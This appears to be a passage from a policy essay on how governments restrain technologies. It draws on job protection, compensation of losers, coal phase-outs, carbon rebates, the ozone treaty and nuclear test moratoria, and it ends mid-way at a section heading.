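Job-protection rules keep people in their existing jobs by making dismissal expensive or giving staff a say over changes at work. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, gives two German examples in a 2026 article in The Korea Times. When the software company SAP reorganised around AI in 2024 and cut about 8,000 positions, it set aside 2.2 billion euros for voluntary buyouts and early retirement. By one estimate, this came to more than three years' pay for each affected worker in Europe. In Hamburg, a works council (an elected staff body) asked a court to make an employer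 ban ChatGPT. The court refused, but the employer still had to defend the case.

Job-protection rules can slow a technology without any government deciding to restrain it. In a phase-out, they hinder restraint because they strengthen the position of workers who want to keep making the old product. Denmark relies on such rules less. Under its "flexicurity" model, firms can dismiss people fairly easily, while the state pays generous unemployment benefits and helps people retrain and find work.

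### The compensation hypothesis

The idea that insurance makes people accept economic risk comes mainly from research on trade. In 1978 the political scientist David Cameron compared 18 rich democracies and found that public revenue had grown most as a share of the economy in those that traded most. He traced this partly to strong unions and left-wing governments, which were more common in open economies. In 1982 John Ruggie, a scholar of international relations, used the term "embedded liberalism" for the arrangement Western governments made after the Second World War, when they opened their borders to trade on the understanding that each could still protect its own people from the worst of the disruption.

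Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) explains how seven small European countries, including Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, adapted to foreign competition. They were too small to shut it out without hurting themselves, so they let industries rise and fall and compensated the people who lost. Business, unions and the state agreed the terms in regular negotiations. In 1998, Dani Rodrik extended the argument to more than 100 countries. He found that more open economies had larger governments, and that the link was strongest where export and import prices swung most, as one would expect if the spending served as insurance.

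Another explanation is that small countries tend both to trade more and to have larger governments for their size, since they spread the fixed cost of a state over fewer people. The economists Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg argued this in the same year as Rodrik. The statistics also measure how much governments spent, not whether the spending made voters accept trade.

Applied to technology, the hypothesis can work for or against restraint, depending on who is insured. Suppose a new machine would cost organised dockworkers 40 a year in wages, and banning it would cost everyone else 70. If the dockworkers' losses count double, as in the earlier model, their loss counts as 80 and the government bans the machine. If social insurance covers half their lost wages, they lose only 20, which counts as 40, and taxpayers pay the other 20. The total is now 60, less than the 70 a ban would cost,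 so the government allows the machine.

The same benefits would help a government keep a ban if the people losing wages were those who made the banned product. Insurance can weaken a demand for restraint that comes from fear of unemployment, but it does little to weaken one that comes from fear of an epidemic or a nuclear war.

### English poor relief and the machines

Frey argues that safety nets speed up the adoption of technology, because workers and their representatives are more willing to accept new machines when the state can promise that losing a job will not leave people destitute. The alternative is force, which Britain used in 1812 when it sent the army against the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines. South Korea and Taiwan suppressed independent unions while they industrialised, but they could also offer factory jobs and rising wages. Frey thinks China now has neither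 a strong safety net nor growth fast enough to make the same offer to workers displaced by AI.

Frey's main historical example is the Old Poor Law, under which every English parish had to tax property and support its poor from 1601 to 1834. By the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per person on poor relief as France. Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, tested whether this relief reduced unrest. They collected poor relief figures for 39 English counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 and counted the food riots in each county in the years after each date. For most of the dates they measured the local taxes available for relief, which may exceed what the poor received.

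In Greif and Iyigun's main estimates, a county that was one standard deviation more generous with poor relief had about half as many food riots. But the effect was no longer statistically significant across the full data once they allowed for changes that affected every county in the same period. It was significant again when they left out the last period, 1816 to 1830, in which the more generous counties had more riots. Greif and Iyigun think relief had by then begun to encourage population growth, which made the poor poorer.

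This timing is a problem for Frey, who cites the work as evidence that relief calmed England while it industrialised, because the calming effect came mostly before factories spread widely. The Luddites revolted when relief was close to its peak in money terms. Annual spending grew from about 4 million pounds in 1803 to nearly 8 million in 1817.

Food riots are also an indirect measure of resistance to technology, because people usually rioted over the price of bread. Of 101 major riots and protests that Greif and Iyigun list for 1770 to 1806, 21 concerned food and only 13 were against new technology. In a separate test, they found that protests over land and enclosure, in which landowners fenced off fields that villagers had used in common, were more frequent where relief was higher. They expected relief to have little effect on these protests, which they regard as less economic in motive.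 But enclosure took away people's livelihoods to make farming more productive, so protests against it are a closer parallel to resistance to machines than bread riots are.

Insurance may also encourage invention. In a shorter paper, *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* (2013), the same economists report that counties with more relief per person produced more patents. They argue that people take more risks when failure will not ruin them. The finding is a correlation, but if relief does encourage invention, a safety net calms workers and also gives governments more new technology to restrain.

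### What threatened workers ask for

If Frey is right, workers who fear a technology should want better insurance against it. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, asked about this in a survey of 3,100 people in Spain's workforce in late 2018. Of these, 53% expected new technology at work to help their job prospects and 19% expected it to harm them. Among those who answered without any prompting, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of new technology and fewer than 5% wanted to slow it down.

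The worried minority wanted the government to slow the change. Support for a slowdown was 28 points higher on a 100-point scale among the most worried respondents than among the least worried, but support for unemployment benefits and social services was no higher. In an experiment within the survey, some people answered questions about technology and their jobs just before the policy questions. Among those whose background suggested they were pessimists, answering these questions first increased support for slowing technology down but did not change support for benefits.

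Gallego and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may value their occupation as well as their income. Many workers threatened by automation earn middling wages, so they may expect to pay more in tax than they would get back. The wording of the questions may also matter. Those on unemployment benefits and social services mentioned higher taxes, but the one on slowing technology mentioned no cost. Fairbrother's four-country survey found that support for a policy falls once people read what it will cost, so the Spanish comparison probably overstates support for slowing technology relative to the other two policies.

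A follow-up to the survey, *Stop tech?*, drew on interviews in 2018 and 2021. Workers at higher risk again favoured measures to prevent or slow automation in firms, and were no more supportive of compensation. However, a European study that Gallego and colleagues cite found that people in routine jobs were more supportive of redistribution, and Fan, Ning and Jing, in *Slowing Down or Adapting to Technological Progress?*, describe the research on this question as mixed and even contradictory.

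None of these surveys directly tests the compensation hypothesis, that people who already have good insurance object less to change, because they measured what people wanted next. A worker with decent unemployment cover might be calmer because of it without asking for more. Opinion may also have changed since 2018. According to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, 60% of registered voters in an American poll in early 2026 thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 6% thought it was moving too slowly. The column argues that better safety nets and training would help people cope with faster change.

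### Paying coal regions to stop

Coal is an old technology, but closing mines and power stations is a good test of compensation because the losses fall on particular towns. In June 2018 Spain's new Socialist government wanted to end coal mining. Its minister for ecological transition, Teresa Ribera, negotiated for six weeks with the unions, the mining companies and the regional governments. In October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019.

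About 1,700 miners and subcontractors stood to lose their jobs. Those over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners got 10,000 euros, plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and a chance to retrain. The government promised 250 million euros in support and investment for the affected areas between 2019 and 2027. That is about 150,000 euros per lost job, but much of it was for new businesses and environmental restoration rather than for the miners.

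Spain held a general election in April 2019, three months after the agreement became law. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compared the results in 108 mining municipalities with those in 416 others in the same three provinces. The Socialists' vote had moved in parallel in the two groups at earlier elections, but in 2019 it rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining areas. Governments usually lose votes where jobs disappear. An earlier study of Spanish towns where firms had moved work abroad found that the governing party lost 1.6 points.

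The extra votes do not seem to have come mainly from the miners. The Socialists gained no more in places where miners were a larger share of the population. They gained more in Asturias, where about 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, than in the other two provinces, where about 20% did. Unions in Asturias held local meetings to explain the agreement, and their leaders told the researchers they respected the minister's honesty about the closing date, though they had wanted a later one. Asturias differs from the other provinces in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the unions won people over.

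The Spanish case is also an easy one. The mines depended on subsidies, and a 2010 EU decision required uncompetitive mines that received them to close by the end of 2018. Many people in the mining areas still hoped for an extension, but the companies had little bargaining power. By the definition used here, the closures were partly restraint and partly the end of an unprofitable business. The election came before most of the money could have arrived, so it measured whether people believed the promise. Coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*, and nobody has had to reopen the agreement.

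Germany had a much larger industry to close. A 2020 law set 2038 as the last date for burning coal to make electricity. The government promised 4.35 billion euros to RWE and LEAG, the two main companies that mine lignite (brown coal) and burn it for power, and in return they gave up the right to challenge the exit in court. Older workers who lost their jobs could draw payments until their pensions began. The coal regions were to get up to 40 billion euros by 2038, about 2 million euros for each of the roughly 20,000 jobs in lignite.

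The law lasted through changes of government in 2021 and 2025, and in 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030 instead of 2038. The payments were not the only reason, since the price of carbon permits was making lignite less profitable. The payments did not noticeably win over voters. The Alternative for Germany, which wants to keep coal, is very strong in Lusatia, the eastern mining region. But the party is strong across eastern Germany, so its success in Lusatia is weak evidence about whether the payments helped.

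### Canada's carbon rebate

Canada tried to compensate almost everyone. From 2019 the federal government charged for the carbon in fuel in provinces that had no adequate scheme of their own, and it returned most of the money to households there as a flat payment. The charge rose every year, and by early 2025 it had reached 80 Canadian dollars a tonne, or 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol (Krugel, *From the gas tank to the furnace consumer carbon charge disappears*, 2025). The last quarterly rebate for a family of four ranged from 220 dollars in Nova Scotia to 456 in Alberta (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025*, 2025).

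The parliamentary budget office calculated that the poorer four-fifths of households, on average, got back more than they paid directly. But when it added indirect costs, such as lower wages and investment income, only the poorest 40% came out ahead, which gave opponents a less favourable figure to quote. *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate*, by Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada, which campaigned for the policy, argues that the second figure rests on unrealistic assumptions and confused the public.

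Many people did not know about the rebates. In July 2019, soon after the first payments, only 55% of people surveyed in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan said they had received one. Counting those who thought they had received nothing, the average guess at the rebate's size was $149 in Ontario and $268 in Saskatchewan, while the true averages were $217 and $444. The first rebates were easy to miss because they came as a credit on one adult's tax return.

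Later that year, researchers calculated the exact rebate for 605 people in the two provinces and showed half of them the figure on a mock-up of their own tax return. Seeing it did not change support for the charge. Those who saw their rebate became more likely to think they paid more than they got back, and this change was concentrated among Conservative voters. Perhaps a definite sum looked small beside a cost they could only imagine. Party loyalty mattered far more than the amount. In May 2020, 75% of Liberal voters in Ontario supported carbon pricing, compared with 32% of Conservatives.

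Switzerland has returned part of its carbon tax to residents since 2008, as a discount on their health insurance bills. More than ten years later, 85% of people surveyed did not know they were getting it. Telling them about it modestly raised support for the existing tax, but not for a higher one. In 2021 voters narrowly rejected a law that would have increased both the tax and the rebate. Telling people about a rebate, as these experiments did, may have less effect than sending them a large cheque that they have learned to expect. Canada made its rebate payments more visible after the surveys ended, but its carbon charge was still scrapped.

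Logg-Scarvell (2025), in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, describes how Conservative politicians and provincial premiers turned the charge into a symbol of the cost of living. Ontario required petrol stations to display stickers about it. The new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the charge on taking office in March 2025, calling it "too divisive" (Daily Hive, 2025). His own party had introduced the policy, and an election was approaching.

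The separate carbon price for large industrial emitters survived. It charged firms for their emissions per unit of output, which protected them from foreign competitors better than a plain fuel tax would have. Most big companies came to accept it, and some defended it because they wanted predictable rules. Olson's theory would predict this for firms, since the government had reached terms with the losers best able to organise. The theory fits households less well. People saw the cost every time they filled the car, and an opposition party organised on their behalf, although under the theory a few cents a litre spread across millions of people should have been politically safe.

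Australia's carbon price was even shorter-lived, beginning in 2012 and ending in 2014, when parliament repealed it after Tony Abbott won an election promising to "axe the tax". The Labor government had compensated industry generously, cut income tax and helped poorer households with energy bills. Logg-Scarvell thinks a major reason for the collapse was that the government never clearly connected these benefits to the carbon price. Canada made the connection more openly and its charge lasted about six years, which suggests that visible compensation helps a policy last longer. It did not make the charge permanent in a country where the main opposition party had promised repeal.

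### Whom to pay, and when

The payments that lasted did so because they went to groups that could have stopped the policy. Spain's government made agreements with the unions and mining companies, Germany's with two utilities that could have sued, and Canada's with large emitters. When American presidents gave up nuclear testing, they made a similar bargain with the weapons laboratories. Canada's rebate for every household persuaded few opponents because no one could sign an agreement on the households' behalf.

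Compensating powerful groups is unfair to people who also lose but have no union or lawyers, and it can be expensive. It also gives firms a reason to exaggerate their losses or to keep an old plant running until the government buys them out.

Compensation for individuals can still work if it covers a loss they can measure. In 2019 Milan banned older, more polluting cars from most of the city. Italo Colantone and three colleagues found that owners of the banned cars became more likely to vote for the Lega, a right-wing party that opposed the ban, but owners who had received compensation from the local government did not. A car owner can compare a payment with the price of a replacement, while a Canadian driver had to guess how much the carbon charge had added to the price of everything else.

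Timing affects whether people believe an offer of compensation. Spain's miners knew their terms a year before the last pits were due to shut, while they could still resist. When redundancy money is paid on closure, little of the promise is left for a later government to break. Regional investment spread over eight or eighteen years is easier to abandon, so it needs a government that people trust, or someone they trust to vouch for it, as the unions did in Asturias. Social insurance is easier to believe in because it already exists and people have seen it pay out.

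Compensation is much less necessary when a government halts a technology before an industry has grown up around it. The American scientists who paused recombinant DNA work kept their salaries, and no European town depended on growing GM crops. People who might have worked in the industry don't know who they are, so they don't ask for compensation. Investors and research companies do know what they have lost, but unemployment benefits don't help them. A government that wants them to accept the decision has to offer something else, such as a date for reviewing the halt or money for related research.

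## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already a multibillion-dollar business when scientists began to suspect them of damaging the ozone layer, so governments that wanted to restrict them faced companies with a lot to lose. Producers began selling CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable. Producers later found uses for CFCs in air conditioning, insulating foam and electronics cleaning, but spray cans were the largest use.

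CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to handle but also lets them last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ozone there, a form of oxygen with three atoms, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Strong sunlight at that height breaks chlorine atoms off the CFCs, and the chlorine attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

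The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs stay in the air for a century or more, so the damage continues long after people stop releasing them.

### A boycott before the ban

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described this danger in 1974. Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the industry campaigned aggressively to discredit the idea, and that an executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told senators it was "purely speculative". Many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway, and demand soon fell by more than half. Giving them up was easy because shoppers could buy pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead.

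In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer, without first proving the harm. A year later the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95%.

Most European governments settled for voluntary limits. Their voters took less interest in the ozone layer, and producers warned that tens of thousands of jobs were at risk. Britain earned much foreign currency from CFC exports, and its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), had great influence with the government. Europe soon overtook the United States as the largest source of CFC emissions. In 1982, under President Ronald Reagan, members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The American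 ban stayed in force, probably because manufacturers had already switched and had little to gain from its repeal.

### The split inside the Reagan administration

After William Ruckelshaus became head of the EPA in 1983, the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC sprays too, which would have cost Americans nothing extra. In *The Battle of Montreal*, Militello (2019) therefore interprets the later treaty as a way to impose on the world a level of protection that already applied in the United States. Negotiations stalled until 1985, when scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. This "hole" alarmed the public, and in August 1986 the main American producers and users of CFCs endorsed mild international limits, roughly a freeze on emissions.

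The EPA wanted much deeper cuts, which the White House budget office opposed. Press reports in 1987 said that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred to encourage people to wear hats, sunglasses and sunscreen, and the ridicule that followed hurt the opponents of deep cuts. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge Reagan to seek the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than controls would cost, even using the industry's cost estimates, and Reagan sided with the EPA.

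Historians disagree about how much the economists mattered. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, argues that economic arguments played a significant role in the decision, though DeCanio had worked on the council's staff and was judging its work as an insider. Sunstein agrees, but Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes Sunstein's account. The lopsided Senate vote suggests that strong controls had wide support regardless of the economic analysis, but the analysis did help the EPA win an argument with the budget office, which cared about costs.

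In September 1987, delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal. The United States had proposed a 95% cut in CFCs and the European Community only a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998. American producers complained loudly, because they had offered to accept a freeze and felt punished for it.

DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were dangerous. When three senators reminded its chairman of this promise, he replied in early March 1988 that the evidence did not yet justify stopping. Later that month a NASA panel confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone, and within days DuPont announced that it would end production. Sunstein adds that CFCs were not especially profitable and that American companies expected to do well in the market for replacements. By 1990 ICI saw the same opportunity, and the European Community, which had asked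 for a freeze three years earlier, pressed for a complete phase-out by 2000. Governments later brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries.

### What people expected it to cost

In official estimates, the treaty's benefits far exceeded its costs. Sunstein gives the EPA's figures for the United States, in 1985 dollars, and a rough calculation for the world that builds on a 1997 Canadian study.

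| Estimate | Costs (billion dollars) | Benefits (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA: all parties carry out the treaty, effects on the United States | 21 | 3,575 |
| EPA: the United States carries it out alone | 21 | 1,373 |
| World, 1987–2060 | 235 | about 1,130 |

Most of the benefits the EPA estimated came from preventing millions of skin cancer deaths by 2165, so they depend heavily on how economists value lives saved in the distant future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death prevented in a hundred years counts for 37% as much as one prevented today, and at 5% it counts for less than 1%. The EPA chose a low rate, and a higher one would have greatly reduced the benefits, although they were 170 times the costs at the rate it chose.

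DuPont said in 1979 that alternatives would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take ten years to develop. Sunstein reports that innovation brought the actual cost to the United States below the EPA's forecast of 21 billion dollars. The world estimate can't be used to test that forecast because it covers many more countries and more restrictions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, disputes in *Doomsday Déjà vu* both that the costs were minimal and that the danger was as great as governments said.

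The phase-out did raise costs for some people, including American asthma patients. Inhalers were exempt for years, but American pharmacies stopped selling the CFC version of the most common one at the end of 2008. The replacements were under patent, and privately insured patients went from paying about 14 dollars a prescription in 2004 to about 25 dollars just after the ban. Patients did not revolt, perhaps because few of them connected the higher price with the ozone layer.

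### Did the substitutes come first?

If cheap substitutes already existed in 1987, the phase-out would be an easy case with few lessons for technologies that lack them. Dialogue Earth takes this view, noting that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Europeans suspected at the time that American producers had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so they could sell them.

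Edward Parson disagrees. He co-wrote the earlier comparison of twelve moratoria and wrote a detailed history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he explains that any competent chemist could list plausible alternatives soon after 1974, but nobody had shown that they would work in real products. When the threat of wide American regulation faded around 1980, DuPont and the other producers ended their research on alternatives within a year, and they resumed it only when the threat returned in 1986. The important breakthroughs came from early 1988 onwards, after governments had agreed to halve production. Parson traces the story of the secret breakthrough to a 1993 article that drew on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's rival.

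The patent record supports Parson. The economist Eugenie Dugoua, in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, compared the molecules that replaced CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. A different method of comparison gives smaller but still large rises of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

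Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, stresses that companies still limited what governments could do, because only they could develop the replacements and bring them to market. This is compatible with Parson's account. The science in 1987 made substitutes look possible, and the treaty gave companies a reason to spend money on finding out whether they would work. A government could not have counted on the same result for a chemical with no plausible replacement.

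### How the rules reduced resistance

The treaty cut production in steps, by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998, and let people keep the refrigerators and cars they already had. Companies could therefore replace most equipment when it wore out.

In the United States, the EPA gave existing producers and importers free, tradable allowances based on their 1986 market shares. A company that found substitutes easily could sell its allowances to one that did not. The scheme also limited the damage to producers' profits. If a cap halves a company's output and the price doubles, its revenue stays the same while its production costs fall.

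Congress took back part of this windfall with an excise tax, which rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. The tax helped the makers of substitutes, whose products competed with taxed CFCs, and it gave the government revenue that it would have lost by abandoning the phase-out early. But it also made smuggling more profitable, and in the mid-1990s American customs officers seized large illegal shipments in Miami and other ports.

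Because essential uses were exempt, few people with a strong case for continuing to use the chemicals had to fight the whole treaty. Some exemptions have lasted a long time. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reported that in 2026 governments were still discussing the use of halon 1301, an ozone-depleting fire-fighting chemical, in civil aircraft.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules limited competition from countries that stayed outside the treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from those countries, so manufacturers had little reason to move factories there. DuPont had warned about such relocation before it accepted a phase-out.

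Poorer countries received a ten-year delay and, from 1990, money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays for new equipment, closure of old plants and training. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had made over 90% of the world's CFCs. Both joined the Montreal Protocol after the fund was agreed. According to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, it had allocated 4.5 billion dollars by June 2026. Germany promised about the same amount to two lignite companies, and the fund's spending was spread over 35 years, so taxpayers in the donor countries hardly noticed it. In 2025 the fund approved 138 million dollars for 286 projects in 101 countries.

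The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), and the ozone layer is recovering as a result. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

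### The illegal CFC-11

All countries were supposed to stop producing CFCs by 2010. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. In 2019 researchers using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners and journalists who visited Chinese foam makers found that the manufacturers used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

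The Chinese government increased inspections, and emissions soon fell. They have returned to the expected level, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found a lasting fall in emissions of another banned CFC.

China had good reason to comply with the Montreal Protocol, having agreed in 1999 to close its CFC plants in return for $150 million from the Multilateral Fund. But the payment went towards closing known plants, and small workshops could still save money by breaking the law. As in Levi's account of compliance, much depended on whether the government would catch violators. Foreign monitors could detect violations, but only the Chinese state could stop them, which it did with little trouble once it tried.

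### HFCs and the American rollback

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFC use by 80–85% by 2047. Congress set its own limits in the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires an 85% cut by 2036. Manufacturers supported the act, and President Donald Trump signed it in December 2020.

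The law caps the total supply of HFCs through allowances modelled on the CFC programme, and it lets the EPA restrict their use in particular products. The Biden administration used that power in 2023 to limit HFCs in more than 40 kinds of product. In March 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would reconsider those limits. It proposed changes in October and completed them on 21 May 2026.

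EPA's final rule, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), keeps the strict limits but delays them. Until 2032, new supermarket systems may use refrigerants with up to 1,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, where the earlier limit was 150 or 300 times. Cold-storage warehouses may use refrigerants with up to 700 times the effect until the same date. Certain semiconductor equipment need not comply until 2030, and installers may fit air conditioners made or imported before 2025 until stocks run out.

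The EPA calls the AIM Act "inherently inflationary" and estimates that the agency's changes will save 976 million dollars between 2026 and 2050. That is about 56 million dollars a year, or some 40 cents per American household. The agency concedes that demand for HFCs may rise while the law keeps cutting supply, which could make them more expensive for everyone else, but it left this out of the savings. Three associations of distributors and contractors, in a joint statement published by PHCC (2026), say the EPA predicted in its own analysis that refrigerant prices would be 12 to 24% higher by 2029. They add that the supermarket limits could not have raised grocery prices, because the limits had not taken effect when the EPA proposed loosening them.

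Those associations and two groups representing manufacturers sued in June 2026, although the associations welcomed the relief for old air conditioners. Cheuk (2026) reports in *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* that they complained companies had invested heavily to meet the old deadlines and could not recover the money. Eighteen states joined the challenge in July. Other businesses wanted the change, and four trade associations whose members depend on refrigeration asked to defend it in court. McKenna (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* that Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia company, sued because it thought the EPA had not gone far enough for cold-storage warehouses. The manufacturers have asked for a timetable that could bring a ruling in 2027.

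The cap has held. An appeals court upheld the EPA's method of distributing allowances in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a refrigerant producer's challenge in June 2026. A new administration could change its predecessor's rules, but removing the cap would take an act of Congress.

### How much trust, insurance and stability mattered

The expected benefit was so large that the phase-out needed little public trust. In the earlier model, if losers' costs count double and nobody compensates them, the EPA's figures imply that the restraint would survive even if Americans believed in only 1.2% of the predicted harm. The harm was also easy to picture because people already knew about skin cancer. They had to believe scientists, but they did not need much confidence in the government. In 1978, the year of the aerosol ban, only about 29% of Americans told pollsters they trusted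 the federal government to do what is right most of the time, down from 77% in 1964.

Social insurance explains even less, since the United States had weaker protection against unemployment than most of Western Europe yet restricted CFCs first, while European governments worried about jobs. Relatively few people worked in CFC production, and the same companies could employ them to make the replacements. Compensation mattered, but it went to producers through free allowances and to poorer countries through the fund.

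Policy stability had a larger effect, because companies' research on substitutes depended on whether they expected regulation to last. In 1995, two Republican congressmen, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, proposed repealing or delaying the phase-out, but producers had already invested in substitutes, and neither bill became law. The HFC lawsuits also show that companies that have converted have an interest in keeping the rules, but they cannot always stop a government from relaxing them for others.

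Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil, was covered by the same treaty but had no cheap replacement. Rich countries were due to phase it out by 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said the alternatives did not work well enough, and the United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. California's strawberry growers kept their exemption until 2016.

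## Political stability and the nuclear test moratoria

The ozone phase-out owed much to stable policy, since CFC producers invested in substitutes once they expected the rules to last. The effect of stability is easier to see in nuclear testing, because governments carry out the tests themselves. No company loses a consumer market when testing stops, and few voters notice. A leader can often halt tests with an announcement, and the same leader or a successor can start them again.

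### Three meanings of stability

Political stability can mean the survival of the regime, low turnover of governments or the durability of a policy, and a country can have one without the others. Italy has had more than sixty governments since 1945 but has been in NATO since 1949. The Communist Party ran the Soviet Union for about seventy years and reversed some of its main policies several times.

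In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policies last because they change only if every veto player prefers the new version to the old one. Suppose a country conducts no nuclear tests, its president wants six a year, and its parliament wants one. Each prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. If both must agree, the country will conduct at most one test a year, because parliament would not prefer two or more to none. If parliament comes to want none, there will be no tests, however much the president wants them. If the president can decide alone, there will be six.

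Having more veto players, or wider disagreement among them, makes a policy more durable but also makes restraint harder to adopt. Tsebelis adds that durable policy can undermine the stability of governments and regimes. A coalition that cannot agree on how to respond to a crisis may break up, and where voters cannot easily remove a deadlocked president, the regime may be at risk.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation, begun in 1978, lasted because Congress closed the agency that had set fares, and because airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. The tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but Congress kept its power to grant new ones and gradually did so. On this account, a reform lasts if it removes the means of reversing it, or if organised groups come to depend on the new arrangement.

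Both ideas bear on credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or would hurt whoever made it. A leader who has only announced a test moratorium can break it with few consequences, at least at home.

### Pauses that one leader could end

Early arms control advocates focused on testing because the great powers would not give up their weapons, according to War on the Rocks. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing, and the United States and Britain joined the pause that autumn, when the three countries opened talks on a treaty. No law or treaty required any of them to stop. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not. France, which had not joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and kept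 the pause despite pressure from military leaders to test.

The pause survived the arrival of a new nuclear power and a change of party in the White House, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who had announced it, ended it in 1961. That July, during a crisis over Berlin, he told his weapons scientists that tests would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected in a note, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in about three months, according to Cortright's *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (2025), and the United States carried out 10 underground that year. The Soviet regime was secure and its leader had not changed, but nobody else in Moscow could stop him from resuming tests.

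In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. American military chiefs accepted it only after Kennedy promised an active programme of underground tests and well-funded weapons laboratories. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, declared another moratorium on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In the United States, campaigners gathered more than a million signatures in three months calling for both countries to stop testing, but President Ronald Reagan refused to join the moratorium. According to von Hippel's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), Gorbachev extended it through 1986 but then gave in to the Soviet military and let testing resume. The United States had kept testing throughout, so Soviet generals could argue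 that only their side was giving anything up.

### Unrest and collapse in the Soviet Union

In February 1989 an underground test leaked radioactive gas at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had conducted most of its nuclear tests. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called for protests, and a mass movement followed, which Gorbachev's loosening of political controls had made possible. The government stopped testing in Kazakhstan and moved its tests to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, where foreign protests helped limit it to one more test, in October 1990.

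In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a new one-year moratorium. The Soviet Union dissolved two months later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the halt and asked the United States to match it. The Semipalatinsk test site was now in independent Kazakhstan, which had closed it. The generals who had ended the previous moratorium had lost money and influence, and Yeltsin wanted good relations with the West.

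Instability therefore helped to produce the Russian moratorium, which has lasted much longer than the two adopted by a secure Soviet regime. The Russian case does not show that collapse generally favours restraint, since another successor might have tested to show strength. Regime survival did not produce restraint in North Korea, which one family has ruled since 1948 and which is the only country known to have conducted a full nuclear test this century.

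### France's change of president

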